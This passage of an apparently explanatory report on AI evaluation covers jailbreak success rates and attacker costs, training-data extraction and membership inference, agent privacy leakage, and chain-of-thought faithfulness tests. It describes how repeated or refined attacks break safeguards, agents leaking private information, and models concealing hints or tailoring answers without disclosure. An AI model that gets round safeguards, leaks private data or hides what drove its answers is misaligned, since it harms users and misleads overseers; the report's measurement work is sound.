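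The judge's errors make even the average gap uncertain. On a labeled set that the team built from 921 items and all the attack tactics, the judge flagged 29.7% of acceptable answers and missed 17.1% of violations. A perfectly safe model would score about 70% at those error rates, but the 39 models averaged nearly 80% without attacks. The judge must therefore have flagged a smaller share of acceptable answers when there was no attack, and that difference alone would create a gap. If the published error rates held under attack, a measured score of 60% would mean that about 81% of answers were actually acceptable, or (0.601 − 0.171)/(0.703 − 0.171). The labeled items may not resemble the models' actual answers, so this doesn't show that the attacks had no effect, but the true gap could be much smaller than 20 percentage points.

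The score also depends on which tactics the benchmark includes, because it gives each one equal weight. Goel and colleagues found that two tactics had a large effect and one had almost none. If two tactics each lowered a score by 50 percentage points and eight did nothing, the average fall would be 10 points, but an attacker who knew which two worked could lower the score by 50.

Other evaluators have reused MLCommons' categories. *TRUSTVIS* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents a small tool that sorts existing test prompts into an earlier version of the categories, then takes a majority vote among three model judges. In its attack test on Llama 2-7B, 350 of 520 prompts eventually produced a harmful answer. The team concluded that the model was especially vulnerable on violent and nonviolent crimes because these categories had the most successful attacks, but they also had nearly all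 the prompts. Their success rates were 67% (126 of 187) and 66% (215 of 324), about the same as the overall rate. Three categories had no prompts at all. A shared list of hazards helps evaluators describe their results in the same terms, but it doesn't make the results comparable if some categories are nearly empty.

### The chance of a break in one attempt

Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. The tracker covers 54 models on requests for help with chemical weapons and 54 on biological weapons. Gray Swan keeps the test items private. The table shows three models whose reports date from November 2026. The figures for 50 attempts are calculated from the published rates.

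| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Chemical, 50 attempts | Biological, one attempt | Biological, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 51% | 2.9% | 77% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 69% | 3.3% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 95% | 6.2% | 96% |

If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance over 50 attempts is 1 − 0.986^50, or 51%. For Gemini 4 Neon, it is 1 − 0.943^50, or 95%. A success rate that looks negligible for one attempt can therefore be worrying when an attacker keeps trying. The relative gap between the models also shrinks, with Gemini 4 Neon about four times as likely as GPT-6.2 Astra to be broken on the first attempt but less than twice as likely over 50.

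However, the attempts may well not be independent, so assuming they are could make the estimate too high or too low. Some requests are easier to refuse than others. Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra never broke on half of the chemical requests and had a 2.8% chance of breaking on each attempt at the other half. The average chance of a break on one attempt would still be 1.4%, but the average chance within 50 attempts would be 38% instead of 51%. If an attack that failed once on a request always failed on it again, repeating it would not raise the chance of a break at all.

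Attackers who learn from their failures succeed more often than the formula predicts. Ghosh and colleagues describe a preliminary study in which PRISM Eval, a testing company, let an automatic tool refine its attacks. The attacks' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Five independent attempts at 8% would have had only a 34% chance of at least one success.

Gray Swan's public contest of November 2026 also suggests that some attackers are more likely to succeed than others. Its 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, an average of more than 1,200 each, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model's safeguards. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, anyone who sent 200 would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. Only 1,179 participants (26%) ever succeeded. Some of the others probably sent only a few messages, but skill must have varied too.

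Gray Swan reports both results as rates per attempt, but the contest counts each message as an attempt, while the tracker's benchmarks include attacks that take several messages. The contest's 2.8% and GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% may therefore reflect different amounts of effort per attempt.

### The attacker's cost in dollars

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, instead estimates how much an attacker would spend. It launched its leaderboard in July 2026, and *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. The team looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that work on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in a domain. The five domains are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To limit the expense, the team first tried every attack on eight requests per domain and ran the full test only on attacks that passed two rounds of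 screening.

The team tested 1,000 attacks assembled at random and 500 chosen by an expert. The average cost is the total spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found.

| Model | Found by random search | Found with expert guidance | Average cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
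| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The differences are large enough that small errors in the method are unlikely to change the order. But these results are from July and don't cover the newer GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 models in Gray Swan's tracker.

The $14,000 is a lower bound. When a random search of 1,000 attacks finds none that work, the searcher can be 95% confident that no more than about 3 in 1,000 would work. The team converted that limit into a minimum cost. Searching longer without success would raise the minimum even if the safeguards stayed the same. The cost also depends on what the provider charges for each query, so halving that price would make the model look half as secure with the same safeguards.

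An average cost can also exaggerate weakness if the search keeps finding minor variants of the same attack. To discount these near-duplicates, Timm and colleagues calculated a second cost, for an attacker who needs only one universal jailbreak and stops after confirming it on about 100 requests. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 as the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in cyber, its weakest domain. By the second measure, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke, at $206, and chemical is the cheapest, at $102. The order of the models stays the same, but a developer using the second measure to decide which of these domains to fix first would move cyber from the top of the list to the bottom.

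Three automatic checks determine whether an attack has worked, and they are more likely to miss a success than to report a false one. Compared with human labels on 600 answers, they wrongly reported success on 2.3% of failed attacks and missed 23.6% of successful ones. An attack that worked on 90% of requests would therefore score about 69%, below the 75% threshold. In biology, the checks missed 33% of successes, so even an attack that worked every time would score about 67%. This may partly explain why the random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. It can't be the whole explanation, because expert-guided attacks passed the threshold in biology ten times against the older Grok 4.3. The miss rate for Claude and GPT models is unknown because the labeled sample contained no successful attacks on them.

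The leaderboard also leaves out attacks that adapt to a model's responses. Timm and colleagues say these attacks can work better against strong safeguards but cost much more to run. The published costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. These costs are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay.

### When attack success rates can be compared

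Before combining results from several studies, a safety team needs to know whether their attack success rates are comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two rates are comparable only if they estimate quantities that make sense to compare and each estimate is accurate. They give the example of a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, which would be unfair at any sample size.

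Published comparisons have made a similar mistake with attack effort. One study reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the first method could succeed on any of 392 answers to each request, while the rival had only one. An attack with a 1% chance per answer would succeed at least once in 392 independent tries about 98% of the time. The team also gave Llama 2-7B unmodified harmful requests 50 times each, at a setting that made its answers vary widely, and at least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. Another study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on that model. The two studies used different judges of success, so the comparison is rough, but repetition may explain much of the success that evaluators credit to clever attacks.

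*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon et al., 2026) found that a change in effort can reverse a ranking. One attack method led another by 32 percentage points under the original settings. With both limited to five answers per request and the first method's separate searches cut from five to one, the first method trailed by 50 points. Equal numbers of answers don't guarantee equal effort, because some methods need far more computation to prepare each attempt. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) therefore proposes plotting the risk of a successful attack against the total computation used, which, unlike the dollar measure, doesn't depend on a provider's prices.

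The harmful requests also have to match across studies. In a FAR.AI talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, the speaker reported that breaking one model took about five hours for a narrow set of biological requests but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. A developer that had concentrated on preventing biological misuse would look strong in a study of those requests and weak in a study of other harms. Some requests are also mislabeled as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged that complying would clearly break the rules in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high success rate on those requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

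Different judges can produce almost opposite success rates because they measure different constructs under that name. Nguyen and colleagues tested one attack method on three models and counted 96.0% success with a program that looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% with a model judge that also considered whether the answer was specific and convincing. The method ranked first of eight by one count and last by the other. When the team read 50 of one model's answers, 31 just restated the request, which was not a refusal but gave the attacker nothing.

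Using one judge throughout removes that problem, but the judge's errors can still differ between systems, as they did for the insurer's two models. This can happen even when the judge is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each break on half of the requests and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly, yet the measured break rates are 46% and 60% because the mix of misses and false alarms differs. False alarms also add up over repeated attempts. Suppose a model never breaks and the judge wrongly reports success on 2.3% of answers, as FAR.AI's checks did. Over 50 attempts with independent errors, the judge would report at least one break on 69% of requests. Evaluators who count any success among many attempts need to check the apparent successes by hand.

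Finally, the models have to be tested with the same safeguards. MLCommons' jailbreak results cover open-weight models, while FAR.AI tested commercial models through their providers' services, which can include extra filters. Even if both had used the same attacks and judge, the difference between their results would partly reflect the filters. The insurer should test each candidate model inside its own chatbot, with the same filter, fraud requests and number of attempts. It can then estimate how often a persistent customer would succeed, which it can't learn from a published resilience gap or the price of a weapons jailbreak.

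## Measuring privacy by how much training text a model gives back

Language models memorize parts of their training text, meaning their weights store enough of a passage to reproduce it. Some of that text contains private information that an attacker can extract, such as names, phone numbers and medical details. Researchers measure this risk with an extraction rate, the share of sampled training passages that a model reproduces. TrustLLM's privacy dimension includes a narrow test of this kind, on Enron email addresses, but research papers and developers' reports on new models usually use a more general one.

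### The standard test

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) sets out the basic procedure. An evaluator splits a passage from the training data into a prefix and a suffix, often of 50 tokens each. The model continues the prefix by greedy decoding, which means choosing the most likely next token at every step. If the continuation matches the suffix exactly, the passage counts as extracted. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable. The evaluator repeats this for thousands of passages and reports the share extracted.

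The result depends heavily on the length of the prefix. Carlini and colleagues extracted 33% of passages from the open model GPT-J with a 50-token prefix and 65% with a 450-token prefix. Both rates are high because the sample favored text that occurs many times in the training data, and the team estimated a rate of at least 1% for the training data as a whole. A longer prefix reveals more of what a model has stored, but to use one, an attacker would already need most of the document. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tried prefixes of up to 800 tokens and still could not extract large parts of several books.

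Requiring an exact match hides near copies. Llama 2 70B reproduces one passage of *The Great Gatsby* about 78% of the time with only an extra space after a dash, so an exact-match test would count the passage as safe. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, whose developer published its training data, on 10,000 Wikipedia passages. The greedy extraction rate was 0.61% for exact matches and 1.62% with up to five token changes allowed. The looser rule is usually better for privacy because an extra space doesn't protect anyone, but a single changed digit makes a phone number useless to an attacker.

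Evaluators also need to know what was in the training data. Without that, they can't draw a proper sample, and a failed extraction may only mean that the model never saw the text. Searching all the training data can also reveal copied text that evaluators would miss if they checked only for the expected continuation. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, searched the complete training data of three open models. Given a 50-token prefix, the models produced the correct next 50 tokens in 1.0% to 2.2% of outputs. But 9.0% to 13.6% of outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from the training data, mostly from other documents.

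### When a match is evidence of memory

A model can also complete a passage it has never seen, because some text is easy to predict. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2's training data with 5,000 similar ones written after its training ended. With 10-token suffixes, OLMo 2 32B completed 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones. The second figure is the false-positive rate, so memorization isn't needed to explain about a quarter of the apparent extraction. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

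To set a threshold, the evaluator calculates how likely the model is to produce the suffix of each unseen passage, called a control, and ranks the controls by that probability. With 5,000 controls and a tolerated false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the 50th highest probability. A training passage counts as memorized only if its suffix has a higher probability than the threshold. At a stricter false-positive rate of about 0.1%, the share of passages memorized beyond what the controls explain was 2.64% for 50-token suffixes and 1.06% for 10-token ones, although the raw greedy rate was far higher for the short suffixes.

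Phone numbers and addresses are short enough that a model might guess them, so tests for them need a control for guessing. GPT-4 may have guessed some of TrustLLM's Enron addresses from the pattern in the examples. An evaluator could estimate how many by running the same prompts about employees of a company whose emails were never in the training data.

### The chance of extraction in n samples

Greedy decoding always gives the same continuation, but chatbots usually sample their words at random. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures the probability that at least one of n samples reproduces the passage. If each sample has probability p of doing so, this probability is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for repeated attacks.

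If a passage has a 1% chance of appearing in each sample, a test that draws one sample will miss it 99 times out of 100. The passage has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, chance of appearing at least once in 100 samples, and a 90% chance in 230. The samples are independent by design, unlike an attacker's attempts, because each is a fresh random draw from the same model and prompt.

Instead of drawing samples, the evaluator can calculate a suffix's probability directly by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. The model can compute all of these in a single pass. For a 50-token suffix to have a 1% chance overall, its tokens need a geometric mean probability of about 91% (0.01^(1/50)). The method requires access to the token probabilities, which providers of commercial models often withhold.

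Greedy decoding can miss even a likely passage. In one test of the open model Pythia 12B, each of the first 36 tokens of the suffix was the model's most likely next token, but the 37th was the second most likely. Greedy decoding took the wrong token there and did not return to the suffix, although sampling would have produced the whole suffix 16.2% of the time.

On 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, Hayes and colleagues found a greedy extraction rate of 1.3% for the smaller Pythia 2.8B. Allowing more samples raised the rate to at most 9.04%, but that maximum includes passages so unlikely to appear that no real attacker would draw enough samples to see them. The greedy rate may be too high for an attacker who can make only a few requests, because matching it takes more than 17 samples if a passage counts only when it has at least an even chance of appearing.

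The choice of test can also reverse a comparison between models. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but GPT-Neo had the higher rate at every number of samples when the team measured the probability of extraction. A buyer relying on the greedy test would have chosen the leakier model. In the OLMo 2 32B study, counting every passage with at least a 0.1% chance of extraction per sample gave a rate of 1.42% for exact matches and at least 2.57% for near matches. The same model and passages produced four extraction rates, the highest about four times the lowest.

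### What open and commercial models gave back

An average extraction rate can hide severe memorization of particular texts. In a study of 200 books and 14 open-weight models, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of passages sampled from a large collection of books, but nearly all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* book. Passages with at least a 50% chance of extraction covered 43% of *Harry Potter*, and those with at least a 1% chance covered 91%. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, the figures were 0.12% and 0.38%. Famous books probably appear many times in training data, unlike most private records, but a low average can also hide the memorization of one person's details.

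A model can also store text that nobody could realistically extract. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used a later book by the same author as a control for *The Da Vinci Code*, and concluded that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of the novel. Only 12.3% was extractable word for word with 95% probability within 100,000 samples. The least likely memorized passages would require about 3 × 10²¹ samples, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to generate at a thousand samples per second. The 68.5% figure is relevant to whether a model contains a copy of a book, and the 12.3% figure to whether a user will ever see it.

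*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a book commercial models reproduced in near-exact stretches of at least 100 words. In tests from August and September 2025, the best runs recovered 95.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Only Claude and GPT-4.1 required a jailbreak. Most of the paper's other experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book.

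Ahmed and colleagues point out that these four figures do not rank the models, because each comes from a single run and the settings differed between models. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% may reflect its safeguards rather than how little it had memorized. The developers have not disclosed the training data, but passages this long are very hard to explain without memorization.

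Extraction tests start from real training text, which most users never type. When Barmina and colleagues gave their three models everyday sentences instead, only 0.4% to 0.9% of outputs contained 50 consecutive tokens of training text. With no prompt, the figure for OLMo 3 32B was 41.4%, but the longest matches were mostly code and coding exercises. An extraction rate counts a software licence and a medical history equally, so a privacy test has to sample personal information separately. None of the three models had been trained as a chatbot, and such training could raise or lower these rates.

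Companies often attach documents to a customer's question for the chatbot to consult, and these documents change which training passages the model gives back. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) tested 50,000 passages on three open models, with and without a document before the prefix. Adding the document reduced the number of extractable passages overall, but strongly memorized passages stayed extractable, and some others became extractable only with the document. The threshold for extractability was very low, about one chance in nine million per sample, so many of the passages that changed status would rarely appear in practice.

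### Guessing whether a text was in the training data

A model can reveal that a record was in its training data without reproducing any of it. If a hospital trained a model on the files of cancer patients, anyone who could tell that a person's file was among them would learn the diagnosis. Membership inference means guessing whether a record was in the training data from the model's behaviour, for example from the probability it assigns to the text. Researchers usually report the AUC, the same statistic as the discrimination score for agents. Here it measures how well the method separates texts in the training data from texts outside it, and random guessing again scores 0.5.

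Some early tests of whether a text was in a language model's training data reported an AUC of around 0.8, but they were largely detecting dates. Evaluators had compared text from before the model's training cutoff with text from after it. *SoK* (2024) showed that a simple program could separate the two groups by vocabulary without querying the model, and that the most useful words were mainly years. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) ran a leading test on older and newer Wikipedia articles, all outside the training data, and the test still told them apart. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri et al., 2024) found that most tests barely beat guessing.

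Evaluators can remove the difference in dates by using checkpoints saved during training. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compares text a model processed before a checkpoint with text it processed afterwards. Both come from the same collection, but only the earlier text could have influenced that checkpoint.

The poor results might have come from weak attacks rather than safe models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by training more than 4,000 small models, the largest with about a billion parameters. They trained some with a given text and some without it, then checked which group the target model resembled in how well it predicted that text. Even this compute-intensive attack stayed below an AUC of 0.7 under typical training conditions. Training one model with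 two passes over half the data, instead of one pass over all of it, raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74.

The same study shows that a training text can be detected even when extracting it is impractical. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack rated most likely to be training data, 713 were, compared with about 500 expected by chance. None of the 713 could be extracted in practice, since even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 samples for a 90% chance of success.

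Later work has found much the same. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026) tested 18 attacks on the OLMo 2 models, and the best reached an AUC of 0.68. Some scores changed by as much as 0.42 when the texts from inside and outside the training data came from different distributions. However, *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) found that attacks succeed when the evaluator combines evidence from many documents. Membership inference may therefore help a publisher with a large archive more than a patient with one file.

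### A guarantee about training

Instead of testing a finished model, a developer can limit in advance how much it could learn from any one record. Differential privacy, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, expresses this limit as a number called epsilon (ε). Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ in one record, and M a training procedure that includes some randomness. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible resulting models,

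Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

If ε is 0, the record makes no difference to the result, and as ε rises, the record can have more influence. Suppose an attacker starts with even odds that someone's record was in the data. After studying the model, the attacker can be at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) sure that it was, which is 52% for an ε of 0.1, 73% for 1 and 99.97% for 8. An ε of 8 therefore guarantees very little in the worst case, although real attacks may fall well short of the limit.

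Epsilon (ε) comes from a mathematical analysis of the training procedure and can't be established by sampling a model's outputs. A developer who trained a model in the ordinary way has no finite ε to report, however little training text the model gives back in tests. Carlini and colleagues note that estimating even a lower bound from experiments can require training hundreds or thousands of models.

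The guarantee also covers only one record at a time. If a person's address appears in 20 documents and each counts as a record, an ε of 0.1 becomes 2 for that address, and the attacker's maximum certainty rises from 52% to 88%. Carlini and colleagues likewise object that differential privacy doesn't prevent a model from memorizing text with many copies. They added in 2022 that training with differential privacy was slow and expensive, and generally produced less useful models.

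### Whether information reaches the wrong person

A chatbot that reads customers' files while it works can violate privacy by sharing them, even if it has memorized nothing. Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, as *Loose Lips* (2026) summarizes it, sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. The insurer's chatbot may be doing its job if it sends a diagnosis to the customer's surgeon, but sending the same diagnosis to the customer's employer would be a serious breach.

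The benchmark ConfAIde tests whether models respect such norms. According to *Loyal Agents* (2026), GPT-4 revealed private information in unsuitable contexts 39% of the time on this benchmark. PrivacyLens extended the approach from a model's answers to an agent's actions and found substantial leakage even when the prompt included instructions to protect privacy.

*Capable but Careless* (2026) tested 15 agents that operate a user's applications, and 12 of them disclosed something unsuitable in more than half of the scenarios. Several of the agents that were best at their tasks were among those that leaked most. Countermeasures that required no retraining cut leakage by 33 to 36 percentage points and also improved task performance. The researchers used three other agents to search for the scenarios, so these rates come from a stress test and not everyday use.

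Someone also has to decide what counts as unsuitable. *AgentCIScope* (2026) bases its rules on companies' privacy policies, agreement between personas and a list of sensitive attributes. Average leakage was 17.1% for credit card details and 29.4% for US social security numbers, but 84.7% for personal preferences. Agents seem to protect obviously secret information better than information that is sensitive only in context. The overall score therefore depends considerably on whether preferences count as private. The evaluator also has to report whether the agent finished its work, because an agent that never sends a message can't leak anything.

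### Four constructs under one name

Extraction rates, membership inference, epsilon and contextual-integrity tests are all classed as privacy metrics, but they measure different constructs, so a good result on one is only limited evidence about the others.

| Measure | Question it answers | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction rate | How much of this training text will the model reproduce, given this prefix and number of samples? | Whether outsiders can detect a record without reproducing it |
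| Membership inference | Can someone tell whether this text was in the training data? | Whether a stronger attack would succeed |
| Epsilon | How much could one record have influenced the model, at most? | What happens to information in many records, or in files the model reads later |
| Contextual-integrity test | Does the model or agent pass information to someone who should not have it? | What the model has memorized |

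If the insurer buys a commercial model and connects it to customers' files, the contextual test is the most relevant and the easiest to run. The insurer knows what is in the files and who may see them, but it has no access to the developer's training data. If it then trains the model on past claims, it can also run a proper extraction test, using those claims as the sample and later claims as controls.

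## Does the model say why? Testing the faithfulness of explanations

Suppose the insurer's claims agent turns down a claim and tells the customer that a receipt was missing. The customer may find this explanation clear even if the agent was really influenced by a note in the file calling the customer difficult. If the missing receipt did matter, the explanation may still not tell staff whether the agent would pay once the receipt arrived.

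Researchers use "explainability" for three different properties. Clarity is whether people find an explanation easy to follow and convincing. Faithfulness is whether the explanation states what drove the answer, which is the sense this report uses. Simulatability is whether the explanation helps someone predict what the model will do with a different input. COMPL-AI tests none of the three, since its "interpretability" score measures calibration.

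An explanation can be clear without being faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because people will act on it. Readable reasoning can also give people a wrong idea of how one step led to another. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) took the reasoning that two models wrote while solving simple maths problems, and deleted one sentence at a time to see whether a later sentence changed. They then asked 80 people which of four sentences had influenced the later one. The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In one example, the sentence that led the model to write "Each sprint is 60 meters" was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", rather than the one that gave the distance. The result doesn't show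 that readers misjudge the main argument, because a sentence can count as influential in this test without affecting the final answer.

### Planting a hint

In the best-known test of faithfulness, an evaluator asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful explanation should mention the hint. The evaluator looks for this in the chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

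faithfulness rate = switches in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025 on two reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Young then used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models and 498 questions on academic subjects. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer. The rates in the table cover all 12 models and come from a model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.

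| Hint | What the model is given | Switches acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A claim that it chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags that appear to contain the answer key | 69.9% |
| Grader hacking | The answer that the automatic grader expects | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | An answer key obtained without authorization | 79.4% |
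| Visual pattern | Reordered options, with the hinted answer always first | Not scored |

Models were least likely to acknowledge social pressure and most likely to acknowledge hints that involved breaking rules. The overall acknowledgment rate was 69.7%, but it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation. OLMo-3.1-32B and QwQ-32B each have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 81.0% and 56.3%.

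DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice the 39% it scored in the earlier study. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments, and the provider may have updated the model. A buyer who compared one model's score from the first study with another's from the second could easily conclude that one model is more honest when the gap came from the tests' wording.

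### Correcting for chance

Some answer changes have nothing to do with the hint, so an explanation of those changes can omit the hint and still be faithful. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that models changed their answers by chance about 1% to 5% of the time, compared with 10% to 30% when given a hint.

To correct for this, let p be the share of questions on which the model moves to the hinted answer, and q the share on which it moves to some other new answer. With n options, n − 2 of them are neither the original answer nor the hinted one. If chance favours no option, it should send about q/(n − 2) of all questions to the hinted answer. Assuming that the model never mentions the hint in those cases,

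corrected rate = raw rate ÷ (1 − q/((n − 2)p)), up to a maximum of 100%

Suppose q is 3% on four-option questions, so chance accounts for 1.5%. A raw rate of 39% becomes 41% if the hint moves 30% of answers, but 46% if it moves only 10%. The correction is therefore largest for weak hints. Young's rates are uncorrected. The consistency hint had the lowest rate and moved only about 11% of answers (650 of 5,976). With the same 1.5% allowance for chance, its rate would rise from 35.5% to about 41%, still the lowest of the five.

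### Mentioning a hint or relying on it

A model may write that a professor favours B, say it will check, and then argue for B. Whether this counts as acknowledging the hint depends on the scorer. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three scorers to the same 10,276 switches. A program that searched for telltale phrases gave an acknowledgment rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of three model judges for the unclear cases raised the rate to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the reasoning depended on the hint, gave a rate of 69.7%.

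The disagreement was largest for the professor's opinion, where the rate was 97.3% with the phrase search and panel but 53.9% with Claude. Models nearly always mentioned the professor, but often not as a reason for their answer. The choice of scorer also changed the ranking, with Qwen3.5-27B first by one method and seventh by the other. Young checked the scorers only against each other, not against human labels, so the results don't establish which was more accurate. The stricter standard is more useful for the insurer, since a customer whose claim failed because of a note in the file isn't helped by an explanation that merely lists the note among the documents.

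Evaluators also have to say whether they scored the model's reasoning, its final answer, or both. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that in 55.4% of 10,506 switches, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but left it out of the final answer. The reverse happened in only 0.5%. A keyword search of GPT-OSS-120B's switches found the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. If customers see only the final answer, a high score for the reasoning gives the insurer little information about the explanations they receive.

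### Newer models and hints that arrive through tools

Most hint tests put the hint in the user's message, but an agent also picks up information from emails, files and search results. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani et al., 2026) tests 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. In one scenario, the model learns something about the user's politics, then gives advice on a county board's vote about resettling refugees. The information comes from either the user's message or a tool, and is either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer the user's preference.

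The team asked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer, which is stricter than mentioning the preference. They counted a case only if the model had taken no firm position when it lacked the information. If F is the share of answers that follow the preference and V is the share of those in which the reasoning states the decision, then

undisclosed tailoring = F × (1 − V)

A model that follows the preference in half of the cases and discloses this in 60% of those cases has an undisclosed tailoring rate of 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. Without this rate, V could be misleading. For example, the two OLMo models rarely disclosed preferences that came from tools, but they also rarely followed them, so their undisclosed tailoring stayed low.

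On all 15 models, undisclosed tailoring was more common when the preference came from a tool than when it came from a message, by 3 to 21 percentage points. Models also disclosed less when they had to infer the preference. Instructing models to attribute every piece of information to its source narrowed this gap between tools and messages on seven models, but on four of those, mainly because undisclosed tailoring rose for messages. The insurer's agent would get most of its information about customers from files, so a test that puts hints in the customer's message would probably make the agent look more open than it is.

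These results don't cover proprietary models. Anthropic wrote in its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

### When an omission is not a falsehood

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. A model's computation is spread over billions of numbers, so any short account has to leave things out. They argue that if omissions are partly a matter of selection, a model asked repeatedly should sometimes mention the hint. They drew 128 samples per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k samples would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance was close to 90% with 16 samples for the small model Gemma 3 4B, but stayed below 50% for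 two other models. Extra samples made little difference when the hint was in metadata or a visual mark.

The rising curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because any model that sometimes mentions the hint will eventually mention it if sampled enough times. A model that mentioned it in 14% of samples would have a 91% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, but a customer reads only one explanation. Chen, Benton and colleagues also found that reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space can't fully explain the omissions. Leaving out the factor that decided a claim is a serious failure whatever the reason, even though Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't make the rest of an explanation false.

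### Cutting and altering the reasoning

An older approach tests whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. They also inserted mistakes and let the model continue. In one problem, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owned at least four, so the correct answer was 7.2%. When the team changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so its answer evidently depended on what it had written.

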